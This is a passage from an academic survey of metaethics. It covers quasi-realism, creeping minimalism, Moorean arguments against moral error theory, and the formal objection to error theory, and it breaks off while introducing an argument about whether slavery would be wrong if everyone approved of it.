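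Rudolf Carnap, in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), explained why there seem to be two questions. To talk about numbers, people adopt what he called a linguistic framework, which supplies number words and rules for using them. Someone who has adopted it can ask what Carnap called internal questions. One is whether there is a prime greater than a hundred, which they can answer by calculating. Another is whether there are numbers at all, and the answer is trivially yes. Philosophers who find that answer too trivial are trying to ask an external question, about whether numbers exist apart from the framework. Carnap thought this question had no theoretical content. He thought the only question left was the practical one of whether to keep talking about numbers, which depends on how well such talk serves our purposes.

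If we apply Carnap's distinction to morality, "Are there moral facts?" has a trivial answer for anyone who uses moral words and condemns torture. The external question becomes whether to go on using moral words. (Carnap would not have applied the distinction here, because he thought value statements were commands in a misleading grammatical form.) This would not satisfy traditional realists, who wanted to know whether anything independent of our moral practice makes its verdicts true. We could have excellent reasons to keep the practice even if nothing did.

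In *Ontology Made Easy* (2015), Amie Thomasson defends easy arguments for existence, and she does not think they establish existence only in some lesser sense. Such an argument might start from the premise "There are five books on the table," which contains no noun for a number. Anyone who has mastered the word "number" may infer that the number of books is five, and therefore that there is a number. Critics object that rules for using words cannot bring objects into existence. Thomasson can agree, because the rules only set the condition for there being a number, and the books meet it. Other critics say that they use "exist" in a stricter sense, for what belongs to the fundamental structure of reality. She replies that if they use the word by its usual rules, the easy argument succeeds, and that if they use it by different rules, they must explain what those are.

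The argument about torture resembles the one about the books more than the one about 11. The sentence about 11 already names a number, so people who doubt that there are numbers can reject it straight away. "Torture is wrong" has no noun for a fact or for wrongness, and a minimalist can say that "fact" enters only at line C, by a rule that every competent speaker follows. But error theorists reject line A because they think that the adjective "wrong" already attributes a property that nothing has. If Thomasson is right, people who accept line A are already committed to line D, but the argument gives no new reason to accept line A.

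Dworkin also thought that questions about moral truth were internal, but in a different sense from Carnap's. On Blackburn's reading, Dworkin thinks that it is a moral remark to say that genocide in Bosnia is wrong, that this opinion is true and we know it to be true, or that the matter is objective, so only moral reasons can support or undermine any of these claims. Blackburn agrees and says he has often made the same point since 1980. But he thinks Dworkin still takes "true" and "objective" to mean something grander than his own view allows. "If Ramsey's path is horizontal in one direction, it is horizontal in both," he writes. That is, if moving from line A to line D adds nothing to line A, then line D can't be used to defend it.

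### What a claim to moral knowledge adds

Step 3 requires only that the judge's verdict be true, but a quasi-realist also has to make sense of Step 2, that the judge knows it is true. The early expressivists could not, because if knowledge is a kind of belief and moral judgements are not beliefs, there is no moral knowledge. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism classes noncognitivists, who deny that moral judgements aim at truth, as moral sceptics.

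In 1990 Gibbard insisted that normative judgements were not beliefs. By 2003 he was no longer clear what he had been denying. People can state the restrictions he describes in declarative sentences, disagree about them and be uncertain about them, as they can with beliefs. The usual objection to counting them as beliefs is that beliefs should fit the world, whereas the world should fit our plans. Gibbard points out that the world should also fit my belief that I must go now, by my going. If that kept his restrictions from being beliefs, it would also rule out everyone's beliefs about what they must do, unless we accept mysterious states of affairs for those beliefs to match.

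Gibbard then suggests that knowledge is reliable belief, and that "reliable" is a normative word because a reliable belief is one we should rely on. When we ask what somebody knows, we are planning which beliefs to rely on, given how people formed them. So someone who says the judge knows that the guard acted wrongly agrees with the verdict and also plans to rely on verdicts formed in the same way.

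We can see what the second part adds by imagining a juror who hates uniforms and would have condemned the guard even for handing out blankets. People who think the guard acted wrongly agree with her verdict, but they would not consult her about the next guard, so they would not say that she knew. People can also plan to rely on someone before there is any verdict to agree with. A nurse who is unsure whether to report a colleague might say, "Ask Miriam, she'll know", before Miriam has heard about the case.

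In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn starts from the idea that people can improve their moral outlook, for example by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. Roughly, someone who claims to know that an act was wrong rules out any real chance that such an improvement would overturn the verdict. (Andy Egan argues that accounts like this have trouble with the thought that one's own outlook might be fundamentally mistaken.) For both Blackburn and Gibbard, a knowledge claim expresses more confidence in a verdict than mere agreement does, and neither explains that confidence by a special faculty for detecting wrongness.

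Gibbard applies his account to a hard case from his teacher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethical thinking of some Hopi people in the late 1940s. Young Hopi men used to bury a chicken up to its neck and compete to pull it out as they rode past. They told Brandt that the chicken felt pain just as people do, and they saw nothing wrong with the game. The actual history is more complicated, so Gibbard imagines a community that fits this description. He thinks the chicken's pain is a weighty reason for its members not to play. But he admits he cannot show that they are worse judges than he is without assuming that they are wrong about the chicken.

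Gibbard still thinks that his conviction may count as knowledge. Deciding how much weight to give to pain is a kind of planning, and people have to plan by their own judgement and should do so carefully. For instance, he would not trust an ethical judgement that he expected to abandon after thinking vividly and repeatedly about the non-ethical facts. A sceptic will point out that the chicken-pullers could be just as careful and call their own opinion knowledge. Gibbard's account allows this, though he would say that they were mistaken. The account lets him talk consistently about moral knowledge, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to settle the dispute neutrally by asking who knows.

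Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, raises a more basic challenge for expressivists. People assess beliefs as justified or unjustified, and a natural explanation is that beliefs aim at truth. They don't criticise desires, such as a craving for ice cream, for going beyond the evidence. So expressivists must explain how a moral judgement can have a practical function like a desire's and still be open to the same kinds of criticism as a belief. Valencia Pacheco argues that expressivists can explain this, and can also explain evidence and reliability in ethics by securing a non-accidental connection between moral judgements and truth.

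In *Expressivism, Truth, and (Self-) Knowledge*, Chrisman (2009) argues that Blackburn and Gibbard successfully answer the objection that expressivism leaves no room for moral knowledge. He is more worried about their treatment of truth, which he thinks threatens the main advantages of their view. If expressivists end up saying everything realists say, it is hard to see how they could avoid realists' problems.

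### Moral facts without traditional realism

Quasi-realists accept lines A to D outright. David Lewis argued that their view was really a form of fictionalism, which would make moral sentences like arithmetical ones as Field understands them. But as Wolfgang Schwarz points out, quasi-realists do not think that the sentences they assert are strictly speaking false. They sincerely assert that torture is wrong. If someone asks whether it is *really* wrong, Blackburn's quasi-realist will say yes, and explain that we use "really" to signal that the matter is not open to debate.

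Gibbard distinguishes two kinds of non-naturalist realist and rejects the explanation of moral judgement given by one of them, the "vast" realists. They think that moral facts are facts like any other, except that they are not empirical. They would then need to explain how people came to be able to detect such facts, as we can explain how our ancestors evolved to perceive the shapes of everyday objects. They would also need to explain why people who disagree with them are less able to detect these facts, and Gibbard thinks they can explain neither.

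"Tempered" realists also believe in moral facts but do not treat moral judgements like instrument readings. Gibbard's example is Dworkin, who advised that "if you can't help believing something, steadily and wholeheartedly, you'd better believe it". As Gibbard says, this would be bad advice for a detective without a proven record of correct hunches, though it may be good advice for someone asking what is worth pursuing in life. But he thinks tempered realists cannot explain why we should investigate the two questions so differently if it is as much a fact that pain matters as that the butler did it.

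Quasi-realists can explain it. On their view, moral judgements are at bottom restrictions on plans, and they resemble judgements about the butler only in that people can disagree about both, and in whatever follows from that. Gibbard therefore accepts most of what tempered realists say. He rejects their claim that we must start from objective facts about wrongness to understand how judgements of wrongness work. Someone can agree with him and still accept every line of the derivation, including its conclusion.

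The derivation in Step 3 contains no claim about objectivity. Even for a realist, then, it could support at most realism in the broader sense, which constructivists can also accept.

### What is left for the two sides to disagree about?

Once philosophers accept minimalism about truth and facts, they can easily extend it to properties, belief, reference and representation. A minimalist can say that torture has the property of being wrong, and mean only that torture is wrong. In 1988 Boyd defined moral realism by three theses: that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of our opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is a reliable way to gain moral knowledge. A quasi-realist can assert all three, reading the second as itself a moral claim. If realists and quasi-realists assert the same sentences, it is unclear what divides them. Jamie Dreier called this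 the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004.

A thoroughgoing minimalist cannot say that quasi-realists believe in moral truth only in a thin sense while realists believe in it in a thick one. According to Golub, minimalists who take their view seriously should also deny that some thoughts represent the world "robustly" while others do so only minimally. On this view, any thought that meets the modest conditions for representing something represents it fully.

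Dreier looked for the difference between realists and expressivists in how they explain moral judgement. To explain what it is to believe that torture is wrong, realists will say that the believer stands in a certain relation to torture and to the property of wrongness. Expressivists will describe someone who opposes torture, or who plans never to engage in it, without mentioning wrongness. They may also say that torture has the property of being wrong, but that is not part of their explanation of the belief. In a later paper that Golub quotes, Dreier writes that on the quasi-realist's account "there is no explanatory weight borne by these normative properties".

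Michael Ridge's theory shows how this difference can remain even when both sides agree about what moral sentences mean. Golub explains that Ridge accepts an account of "ought" that fits well with Kratzer's. On this account, "You ought to donate a large part of your income" means that any acceptable standard of practical reasoning would recommend donating it. A realist might add that "acceptable" refers to the property of acceptability. Ridge instead explains what it is to judge a standard acceptable, which he thinks involves a practical stance resembling a desire. So if moral talk presupposes a moral standard, expressivists can agree that it does and give their own account of what it is to accept one.

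Golub reports two early objections to Dreier's test. Chrisman pointed out that the test has trouble with false claims. If someone says it is wrong to help strangers, we cannot explain what this means by citing the fact that it is wrong, because there is no such fact. Simpson (2020), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, thinks Dreier's answer is almost correct, but objects that it does not separate expressivists from error theorists, because error theorists cannot explain moral beliefs by citing wrongness either. Simpson therefore asks whether representation helps explain what moral sentences mean. Realists and error theorists can say it does, because a sentence can represent an act as wrong even if no act is wrong, while expressivists say it does not.

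Gibbard raises a different worry about his own explanation. He uses "plan" in an unusual sense, in which a binge drinker can plan to stay sober on Saturday even though he knows that he will get drunk. A non-naturalist could say that such a plan is simply the drinker's belief that he must stay sober. Gibbard would then have explained beliefs about what people must do in terms of those same beliefs, and the test would not distinguish the two views.

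Gibbard replies by describing how planning normally works. People imagine a situation, decide what to do in it, and often do it when the time comes, although appetite or dread can overwhelm the plan. But a non-naturalist could accept this description and add that the state described is a belief about independent reasons. Gibbard concedes that the two explanations might then be two ways of saying the same thing. His remaining argument is that a state could have all the usual causes and effects of a belief and still be unintelligible, as Mackie's complaint about properties with "to-be-doneness" built into them suggests, whereas nobody could seriously worry that a plan to leave at noon is unintelligible. This argument will persuade people who already find non-natural properties baffling. T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that a reason is simply a consideration that counts in favour of something, is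 unlikely to think such an explanation is needed.

Golub argues that no test of this kind will work for someone who accepts minimalism across the board. Golub focuses on Simpson's version as the most promising, and the argument depends on what "representation" means. It might mean a general relation that all meaningful language has to the world, whether the subject is tables, numbers or torture. Minimalists deny that any such relation explains meaning, so on this reading they could not be realists even about tables. But Blackburn and Gibbard want to be realists about tables and quasi-realists about morality.

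Alternatively, "representation" might mean causal tracking. Our thoughts about tables vary with the tables around us, and a minimalist can agree that this helps to explain what "table" means. Blackburn and Gibbard could then say that "wrong" does not track anything in this way. But many non-naturalist realists, such as David Enoch, think that moral facts have no causal powers, so they also deny that "wrong" tracks wrongness. The test would fail to classify them as realists, although their views are among the most strongly realist. Counting a view as realist if it uses *either* kind of explanation does not help, because the test would still include the general relation that minimalists reject. Golub concludes that minimalist expressivists should regard their view as compatible with genuine realism.

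Simpson has since argued that an explanation can appeal to what a particular area of talk is about without appealing to a general relation between words and the world. For example, we can mention tables when we explain talk about tables but leave out wrongness when we explain talk about wrongness. This separates Enoch from Blackburn only if Enoch mentions wrongness in explaining moral thought, and it is not obvious how a property without causal powers could help explain it.

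Other philosophers disagree about how much the difference between expressivism and realism matters. Schroeter and Schroeder argue against Gibbard's claim that his expressivism can vindicate realism about moral discourse. Critics often accuse reductive realists about normative properties of relativism, saying that their view allows two conflicting judgements both to be true. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that these realists can reply in the same way as quasi-realists, and that the remaining difference between their view and expressivism is unimportant.

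Golub's argument should not trouble traditional realists. Golub assumes that a good test must be acceptable to minimalists, and grants that many realists have no reason to agree. Someone who thinks that "wrong" refers to wrongness, and that this relation explains what the word means, plainly disagrees with Blackburn about how moral judgement works. The judge cannot resolve that disagreement by going from line A to line D, because the derivation contains the same sentences whichever side is right.

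## Moral certainty as evidence against error theory

The derivation in Step 3 starts from "Torture is wrong". Error theorists give arguments for rejecting that claim. Many of their opponents think they can dismiss these arguments without finding the mistake in them, because nobody could be as sure of the arguments' premises as they are that torture is wrong.

### Why error theorists think that nothing is wrong

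Most people are error theorists about astrology. Astrologers' claims about Leos and Scorpios assume that the planets shape people's characters. The planets don't, so the claims are mistaken, however carefully astrologers draw up their charts. In *On the possibility of wholesale moral error*, Akhlaghi (2021) uses astrology as an example of wholesale error, in which all the claims in a subject are false or all of them presuppose something false.

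To defend a similar view of morality, a philosopher has to find something that moral claims imply and then argue that it does not exist. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), thinks that they imply a special kind of reason. Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, sets out his argument:

1. If there are moral facts, then there are categorical reasons.
2. There are no categorical reasons.
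3. So there are no moral facts.

A categorical reason applies to people regardless of what they want. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to take an umbrella, but loses that reason if they stop minding getting wet. The guard enjoys torturing the prisoner, and stopping might not get him anything he wants. If he has a reason to stop anyway, that reason is categorical.

Mackie argued partly from disagreement. He thought the best explanation of deep moral disagreements is that people's judgements reflect their different ways of life. He also argued that moral facts would be "queer", unlike anything else we know of. Philosophers interpret this objection in several ways. His objection may be that people would need a special faculty to detect moral facts, that nobody can explain how moral properties depend on non-moral ones, or that merely recognising a moral fact would have to motivate people.

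Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) develops the complaint about queerness. Olson argues that moral facts would imply that some facts count in favour of certain actions, independently of anyone's desires or any institution's rules. The rules of chess count in favour of moving a bishop diagonally, but only for people playing chess. Olson thinks the unconditional relation is so strange that we should not believe in it. He offers no further argument for this, because he thinks it is "metaphysical bedrock". He also thinks reasons for belief would involve the same relation, so he rejects those as well.

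Bart Streumer, in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), argues that there are no normative properties. Two acts cannot differ in wrongness unless they also differ in some way that we could describe without normative words. In principle, we could therefore describe every way of being wrong without normative words and join the descriptions with "or". The combined description would necessarily apply to all wrong acts and no others. Streumer thinks that two descriptions that necessarily apply to the same things ascribe the same property, so wrongness would have to be a descriptive property. But he argues that wrongness can't be a descriptive property, because if it were, we could say which one, and we can't. He concludes that nothing has the property of being wrong.

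None of these arguments depends on people being bad at moral judgement. If the arguments succeed, the judge does not know that the guard acted wrongly, just as nobody knows that Saturn makes people gloomy, because in both cases there is no such fact.

### Moore's hands

In 1939 Moore claimed to prove that the external world exists by holding up his two hands. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, puts this proof beside an argument against error theory. Slightly shortened, they are:

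| The external world | Morality |
|---|---|
| If there were no external world, I would not have hands. | If error theory were true, torturing children for fun would not be wrong. |
| I have hands. | Torturing children for fun is wrong. |
| So there is an external world. | So error theory is false. |

Both are now called Moorean arguments, although Moore, a committed moral realist, never used one in ethics. Renford Bambrough did in 1979, starting from the claim that a child about to have painful surgery should be given an anaesthetic.

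Moore explained his thinking in a reply to Bertrand Russell. He counted four assumptions behind Russell's doubts about whether anyone can know for certain that they are looking at a pencil, and said he was more certain that he was looking at a pencil than he was of any of the four. Most of us treat Zeno's arguments against motion the same way. Zeno argued that anything that moves must complete infinitely many tasks, which nothing can do. Most people can't say exactly what is wrong with this argument, but they know that cars move, so they conclude that it contains a mistake.

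The obvious objection is that the moral version begs the question, since error theorists deny that torture is wrong. Huemer (2005), in *Ethical Intuitionism*, replies that this objection applies equally to both sides. He considers an error theorist who argues that good and bad would have to motivate every rational being, that nothing could do this, and that good and bad therefore do not exist. A realist can instead start from the premise that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain and conclude that one of the error theorist's premises is false. Each side relies on premises that the other rejects, and it should not matter which argument came first. Huemer thinks we should accept the argument with the more plausible premises, and he finds the realist's premise far more obvious than the claim that nothing could motivate every rational being.

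Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, makes this comparison for particular error theorists. His premise is that it is wrong, at least other things being equal, to burn someone alive for the reading light. Almost everyone is very confident of this. Olson's argument requires both that moral claims imply his unconditional relation and that this relation is too strange to exist. Many naturalists, constructivists and expressivists reject the first claim, and the appeal to bedrock will not persuade anyone who does not find the relation strange. Streumer's argument requires his criterion for when two descriptions ascribe the same property, and philosophers have been proposing counterexamples to such criteria for fifty years. For instance, having three angles and having three sides seem to be different properties of a triangle, though no triangle could have one without the other.

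David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), also takes a comparative approach. Cowie (2023), in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, reads him as claiming that error theory's troubling moral consequences are enough reason to reject it. Cowie points out that one could make the weaker claim that they count against it.

Fuqua's defence draws on similarities between moral certainties and Moore's examples. Like "I have hands", "Genocide for recreation is wrong" is extremely plausible from the start, and people need no expertise to see that it is true. They do not normally infer it from anything else. Nearly everyone who considers it agrees, and most people take it so much for granted that they never say it. Fuqua concludes that if philosophical arguments cannot overturn the belief that we have hands, they cannot overturn this belief either. But he allows that empirical evidence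 might, for instance by showing that our faculties for forming moral beliefs are unreliable.

One might worry that this makes morality too hard to challenge. Akhlaghi objects to the idea that we already know error theory to be false, partly because it implies that error theorists have overlooked something everybody knows. The idea also makes it harder to explain how morality differs from astrology, whose practitioners could be just as certain. Sampson avoids some of this objection because he does not think moral certainties are immune to argument. He compares premises case by case, so a better argument for error theory could in principle succeed.

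Sampson also insists that the comparison is about how confident people ought to be, not how confident they are. Otherwise anyone could refute an unwelcome argument by being stubborn. But this requires some way of telling when confidence is deserved.

### McPherson's five indicators

McPherson begins with a restaurant bill. Two friends work out what each of them owes and get different answers. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can accept her answer without finding the other's mistake. Their knowledge of who is better at sums is indirect evidence about the bill. McPherson thinks that Moore's argument derives whatever force it has from similar indirect evidence, and he lists five indicators:

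1. how confident people are in the common-sense claim and in the philosophical claim that conflicts with it
2. whether people without philosophical training already accept the philosophical claim
3. how much of what people believe would have to change if they accepted it
4. how well each claim fits our best examples of good reasoning and successful inquiry
5. how vulnerable the common-sense claim is to debunking, that is, to a credible explanation of why it seems well supported that gives us reason to doubt that it is

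Moore's claim that he has hands does very well on the first four. McPherson thinks the fifth may be a draw, because without specific evidence that an evil demon is deceiving us, the demon hypothesis doesn't credibly explain why people would falsely believe they have hands.

People are as confident that torture is wrong as they are that they have hands. McPherson is very sure of it himself, and he grants that few people would disagree. But he finds the claim about torture weaker on the second indicator because, as ethics teachers know, many people who have never studied philosophy think that morality is an illusion. Fuqua replies that nearly everyone agrees that recreational genocide is wrong, whatever their theory of morality. This is true but does not answer McPherson, who had already granted such agreement about torture. His objection was that many people without philosophical training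 accept error theory.

A better reply is that many of these supporters may not hold the theory at all. Bush and Moss found that hardly anyone in their sample understood what philosophers mean by "objective", so students who call morality an illusion may only mean that people disagree about it. McPherson considers the related objection that these students are confused, and answers that most people defend even their correct opinions badly. But this answer only covers people who hold a theory and defend it badly, and these students may have misunderstood the theory.

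Someone who stopped believing in moral facts would lose only their moral beliefs, whereas someone who stopped believing in the external world would lose nearly all their beliefs, including most of their moral ones, since they could no longer believe that slavery had ever existed. Fuqua objects that moral beliefs are among the most important people have, because they guide how people punish, praise and live. Some error theorists think that people could go on making moral judgements in everyday life, either as a useful fiction or as ordinary beliefs that they set aside when doing philosophy. Cowie doubts that this would work, because the judgements might no longer motivate people, or people might have to hold them irrationally.

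McPherson discusses an error theory like Joyce's, which concerns only morality. Olson and Streumer also reject reasons for belief, and this affects the fourth indicator too. Physics would be unaffected if there were no moral facts. But if there are no reasons to believe anything, then experimental results are not a reason to believe a theory in physics. Sampson uses this point by taking as a premise that his vivid memory of eating toast for breakfast is a reason to believe that he ate it. The wider the error theory, the more it resembles the scepticism that Moore attacked, and the better a Moorean argument against it should work.

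McPherson regards debunking as perhaps the most serious problem. Someone arguing against an error theory of beauty would be unwise to start from "I am very beautiful", because people tend to overestimate themselves. "Some sunsets are beautiful" would be a safer premise. He thinks moral judgements in general are more like the first premise. Psychologists have found that disgust influences moral judgements. People also adjust their values to suit their interests, like a union leader whose views change after a promotion to management. Gilbert Harman suggested that people think harming is worse than failing to help because of a tacit bargain between the rich and the poor, since everyone gains from a ban on harm but a duty to help would fall mostly on the rich.

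Most of these explanations have little to do with torture. A promotion may change what someone thinks about strikes, but is unlikely to change their view of hurting children for fun. Harman's bargain explains why we distinguish harming from not helping, but not why we object to harm. Mackie's explanation applies better to torture, because he could say that people agree about it where their ways of life overlap. Evolutionary explanations, which bear on how anyone could know moral facts, apply better still. McPherson claims only that there are more credible candidates for debunking moral beliefs than for debunking the belief that we have hands, not that any of them succeeds. Fuqua replies that debunkers also threaten mathematics and science, but this does not seem to remove the difference.

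So the moral argument is probably weaker than Moore's. To find out whether it is too weak, McPherson looks at arguments of the same form that fail. Suppose a physicist reports that a brick is mostly empty space, and somebody raps on the brick and says that the physicist must be wrong because it feels solid. This argument fails because people can easily confuse being solid with having no visible gaps, and experimental physics is a better guide than touch. Fuqua can agree about this case, because the evidence that the brick isn't solid is empirical.

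McPherson's other example is closer to the dispute about morality. Some metaphysicians think only objects without parts exist, so there are no tables, only tiny things arranged in the shape of tables. Pointing at a table seems a poor reply to them. People who accepted the theory could keep almost all their beliefs by replacing "table" with "things arranged tablewise", and they may never have been sure of more than that such things exist. McPherson thinks the argument about torture resembles the reply about the table on most of the indicators. But he admits that some philosophers accept that reply, and that if they are right, the moral argument looks better too.

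The comparison also leaves out the strength of the case for error theory. McPherson insists that every Moorean argument must be judged against the particular argument it opposes, and he allows that the moral version may defeat weak arguments for error theory. The belief that torture is wrong could therefore be less secure than the belief that hands exist and still be much more secure than the claim Olson treats as basic.

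Huemer hoped to establish a stronger conclusion. He recommends adjusting our beliefs about cases and principles until they fit together, keeping the ones that seem most obvious. He thinks this process is very unlikely ever to lead to error theory, because error theorists reject all our moral beliefs at once. McPherson replies that a devoted astrologer could say the same about astrology. No argument would change the astrologer's mind, and giving up astrology would mean rejecting all their astrological beliefs at once, but this does not make those beliefs reasonable.

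### When the opponent explains the mistake

Scarfone, in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, distinguishes presumptive from dialogical support instead of adding up indicators. According to Scarfone, "Some things are wrong" starts with presumptive support because it appears to be true, and people may trust appearances as long as nothing counts against them. A defendant is likewise presumed innocent, and the defence does not have to prove anything until the prosecution produces evidence. Dialogical support is the support a claim still has after somebody has argued against it. An opponent of error theory who simply repeats that some things are wrong is like a lawyer who responds to incriminating evidence by reminding the jury of the presumption of innocence.

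This seems to prove too much, since it would also prevent us from dismissing Zeno. Scarfone answers that Zeno never explained why things appear to move if they do not, whereas error theorists do explain why torture appears to be wrong. Mackie thought people project their feelings onto the world. When an insect disgusts us, we describe the insect itself as disgusting, and when we disapprove of an act, we come to think of wrongness as a property of the act. Joyce and Olson appeal to evolution. Streumer argues that people find moral claims so plausible because they cannot believe the alternative.

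But explanations of this sort are easy to come up with. Suppose Zeno had added that the mind joins still scenes together, as it does when we watch a film. He would have explained why things appear to move, but given no one a reason to doubt that cars move. Scarfone's distinction matters only if the error theorist has a credible explanation, and an opponent can challenge its credibility without repeating that torture is wrong.

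Sampson does this for several explanations. Streumer argues that nobody can believe his theory, because anyone who did would think there was no reason to believe it, and nobody can hold a belief while thinking there is no reason for it. Sampson replies that this would at most explain why people do not accept the theory, not why they are so sure that burning someone to get light to read by is wrong, since they could suspend judgement about both. Streumer also agrees that people can believe an error theory restricted to morality. An opponent can therefore first refute the restricted theory, using the premise that the burning is wrong, and then infer that Streumer's wider theory is false too.

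Olson suggests that moral thinking evolved to make people keep to useful rules when they were tempted to break them, and that distress at the suffering of others helped to produce the belief that causing it is wrong. Sampson points out that neither idea explains why people think a vivid memory of eating toast is a reason to believe they ate it. People are seldom tempted to believe things against what they take to be the evidence, and nobody suffers in the example. This reply works against Olson's full theory, but someone who followed Joyce in rejecting only moral facts could accept that the memory is a reason for belief and apply the evolutionary explanation only to beliefs about torture.

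Another suggestion is that people reject error theory because it would be upsetting to believe. Sampson, drawing on Huemer, answers that it would also be comforting in some ways. People would be relieved to learn that they have no obligation to give away large sums of money, and the theory appeals to some philosophers because they like to think of themselves as hard-headed.

Scarfone is right that the presumption is not enough once there is a serious explanation of the supposed error. But someone who examines that explanation and finds it doubtful is no longer relying on the presumption alone. The argument from certainty is then only as strong as the case against debunking arguments, and philosophers remain deeply divided about the evolutionary version of those arguments.

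### Is everything permitted if nothing is wrong?

Error theory sounds worst when people take it to mean that acts like torture are permitted. If a lawyer tells a court that a guard did nothing wrong, people will understand that the guard was allowed to do what he did. Christine Tiefensee and others have turned this into a formal objection. In standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, an act is permissible if and only if it is not impermissible. Error theorists deny that torture is impermissible, so they seem committed to saying that it is permissible. But they also deny that anything is permissible, so they seem to contradict themselves.

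Olson replies that "not wrong" suggests "permissible" without entailing it. People who call an act "not wrong" are usually applying some moral standard, so their listeners assume the act meets it. An error theorist can cancel the suggestion by adding that nothing is permissible either. Cowie draws a parallel with people who do not believe in spiritual purity. They think nothing is spiritually pure, but they do not have to conclude that everything is spiritually impure.

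In *Why formal objections to the error theory fail* (2021), Streumer and Daniel Wodak argue that the formal objection would rule out too many reasonable views. Error theorists can resist the objection by treating the principle linking the two words as a very abstract moral claim, and so as untrue. Tiefensee and Gregory Wheeler deny that the objection rules out too much. Streumer and Wodak reply in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?* (2023) that the principle is much more contentious than philosophers often assume.

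Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, thinks error theorists can keep the principle if they distinguish two senses of "permissible". Killing in self-defence is strongly permissible because something justifies an act that would otherwise be forbidden. Pouring coffee is weakly permissible, only because there is no reason against it. If there are no moral reasons, nothing is strongly permissible but everything is weakly permissible, and the contradiction disappears.

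Hamer's solution is neat, but it also shows why error theory is so hard to accept. It makes torturing a child weakly permissible, like pouring coffee, because no moral reason counts against either. Error theorists don't recommend torture or say that anything justifies it, and they can hate it as much as anyone, but they still have to deny that there is any moral reason against it.

In a footnote, McPherson wonders whether his certainty about torture is really the certainty that it is wrong *rather than okay*, or that *if* anything is wrong, torture is. Error theorists can accept the conditional claim. They can also deny that torture is okay, if "okay" means that something justifies it. But many people are also certain that there is a moral reason not to torture a child, and error theorists cannot agree with that in any sense. So McPherson's suggestion explains away at most part of the certainty.

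### Does everyone have to accept something terrible?

Cowie grants that error theory has disturbing consequences, the worst being that the claim "the Holocaust was morally problematic" is not true. He argues that every other theory has consequences nearly as bad, because philosophers have found that our firmest moral convictions conflict with one another.

One of Cowie's examples concerns runaway trolleys. Many people think it is permissible to divert a trolley away from five people and towards one, but not to push a large man in front of it to save the five. Frances Kamm's principle gives the intuitive verdicts in important cases, but it relies on a distinction between a death that is a causal means to saving the others and one that is just another aspect of saving them. Shelly Kagan doubts that this distinction matters morally, any more than it matters whether someone acts on a Wednesday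 or a Sunday. Cowie concludes that anyone who believes in moral truths must either accept a distinction that seems irrelevant or give up some of the intuitive verdicts.

Larry Temkin gives another example, about pain. Making a pain slightly milder but much longer seems to make it worse. It also seems that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. And no length of time with an itchy mosquito bite seems worse than a day of torture. These claims cannot all be true, because if we kept making the torture slightly milder but much longer, each step would make things worse, yet we would eventually reach the itch. Error theorists do not have to choose which claim to give up, since they do not think that anything is morally better or worse than anything else.

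In *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, Kahn (2025) objects that having no opinion about a technical distinction is different from finding it irrelevant. Most people have never thought about Kamm's distinction, so accepting it would not conflict with their convictions. If it sorts the cases well, that may be evidence that it matters. He adds that Cowie has not shown that every other solution must fail. More importantly, ordinary people have firm opinions about the Holocaust but not about elaborate trolley cases or abstract principles for ranking pains.

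Kahn then argues that error theorists face these problems too. They reject all moral claims, so they must reject any intuitive moral claim that realists have to reject. Cowie had anticipated this and replied that realists must also *accept* terrible claims, such as that it is permissible to push the man. Kahn answers that error theorists must accept that it is not impermissible to push him, and that this is just as counterintuitive. They must also accept that it is not impermissible to kill any number of people in a gas chamber.

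Olson and Cowie dispute whether "not impermissible" is as bad as "permissible", so Kahn has not quite shown that error theorists do at least as badly in every case. He does not need to, because a realist may have to accept a strange conclusion about a trolley case, whereas an error theorist has to give up the clearest examples of wrongdoing that anyone has. Cowie himself says that the consequences of error theory may be "a bit" worse than those of its rivals, which seems to understate the difference.

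The paradoxes have some bearing on the argument from certainty because they show that a moral claim can seem obvious and be false. Each of the claims about pain seems obvious, but at least one is false. In *A New Case for Moral Skepticism*, Cowie (2025) has since used paradoxes to argue for moral scepticism without relying on disagreement or debunking. But nobody has derived a contradiction from the claim that torturing children for fun is wrong, and Sampson and Fuqua need only one such claim.

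### Which premise would be false?

If the Moorean argument is sound, then torture is wrong, so at least one moral claim is true and error theory is false. If people also believe such claims on good grounds, as Fuqua thinks they normally do, they have moral knowledge. But the argument might be sound and still fail to transmit support from its premise to its conclusion, in which case no one could come to know that error theory is false by reasoning this way.

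None of the argument's premises is about objectivity, so realists, constructivists and quasi-realists can all use it. Fuqua favours realism, but he says his view does not settle what moral facts are like and realists have to defend their position on other grounds. The argument does exclude some views besides error theory. For example, if "Murder is wrong" only meant "I disapprove of murder", people could know it by examining their own feelings, and Fuqua does not count that as moral knowledge.

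Huemer concludes from the badness of nuclear war and the superiority of enjoyment over agony that either good and bad need not motivate every rational being or something can motivate them all. Joyce's argument leaves a similar choice. If the guard acted wrongly, then either there are categorical reasons or there can be moral facts without them. Someone can be completely certain that torture is wrong and have no idea which of Joyce's premises is false. A realist may prefer the first answer and a constructivist the second, though some constructivists think that reason itself gives everyone categorical reasons, and some naturalist realists think that moral facts do not require them.

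## From moral facts to objective moral facts

Suppose the Moorean argument succeeds, and it is a fact that torturing children for fun is wrong. Constructivists can accept this, and so can cultural relativists, who think an act is wrong when it violates a culture's standards. So Step 4 does not follow from Step 3 alone.

To reach Step 4, the judge needs another premise, about what the wrongness of torture depends on. Skill in moral judgement may help here, because Ronald Dworkin and David Enoch have both argued for objectivity from premises that are at least partly moral. Dworkin asks what would still be wrong if people's attitudes changed, and Enoch asks how people should treat each other when they disagree.

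### Would slavery be wrong if everyone approved of it?

Imagine a society in which everybody approves of slavery, even the slaves, whose parents taught them that serving was their purpose in life. Most people think that slavery would be wrong there too, because the owners would still work people to exhaustion and sell their children. This suggests a simple argument:

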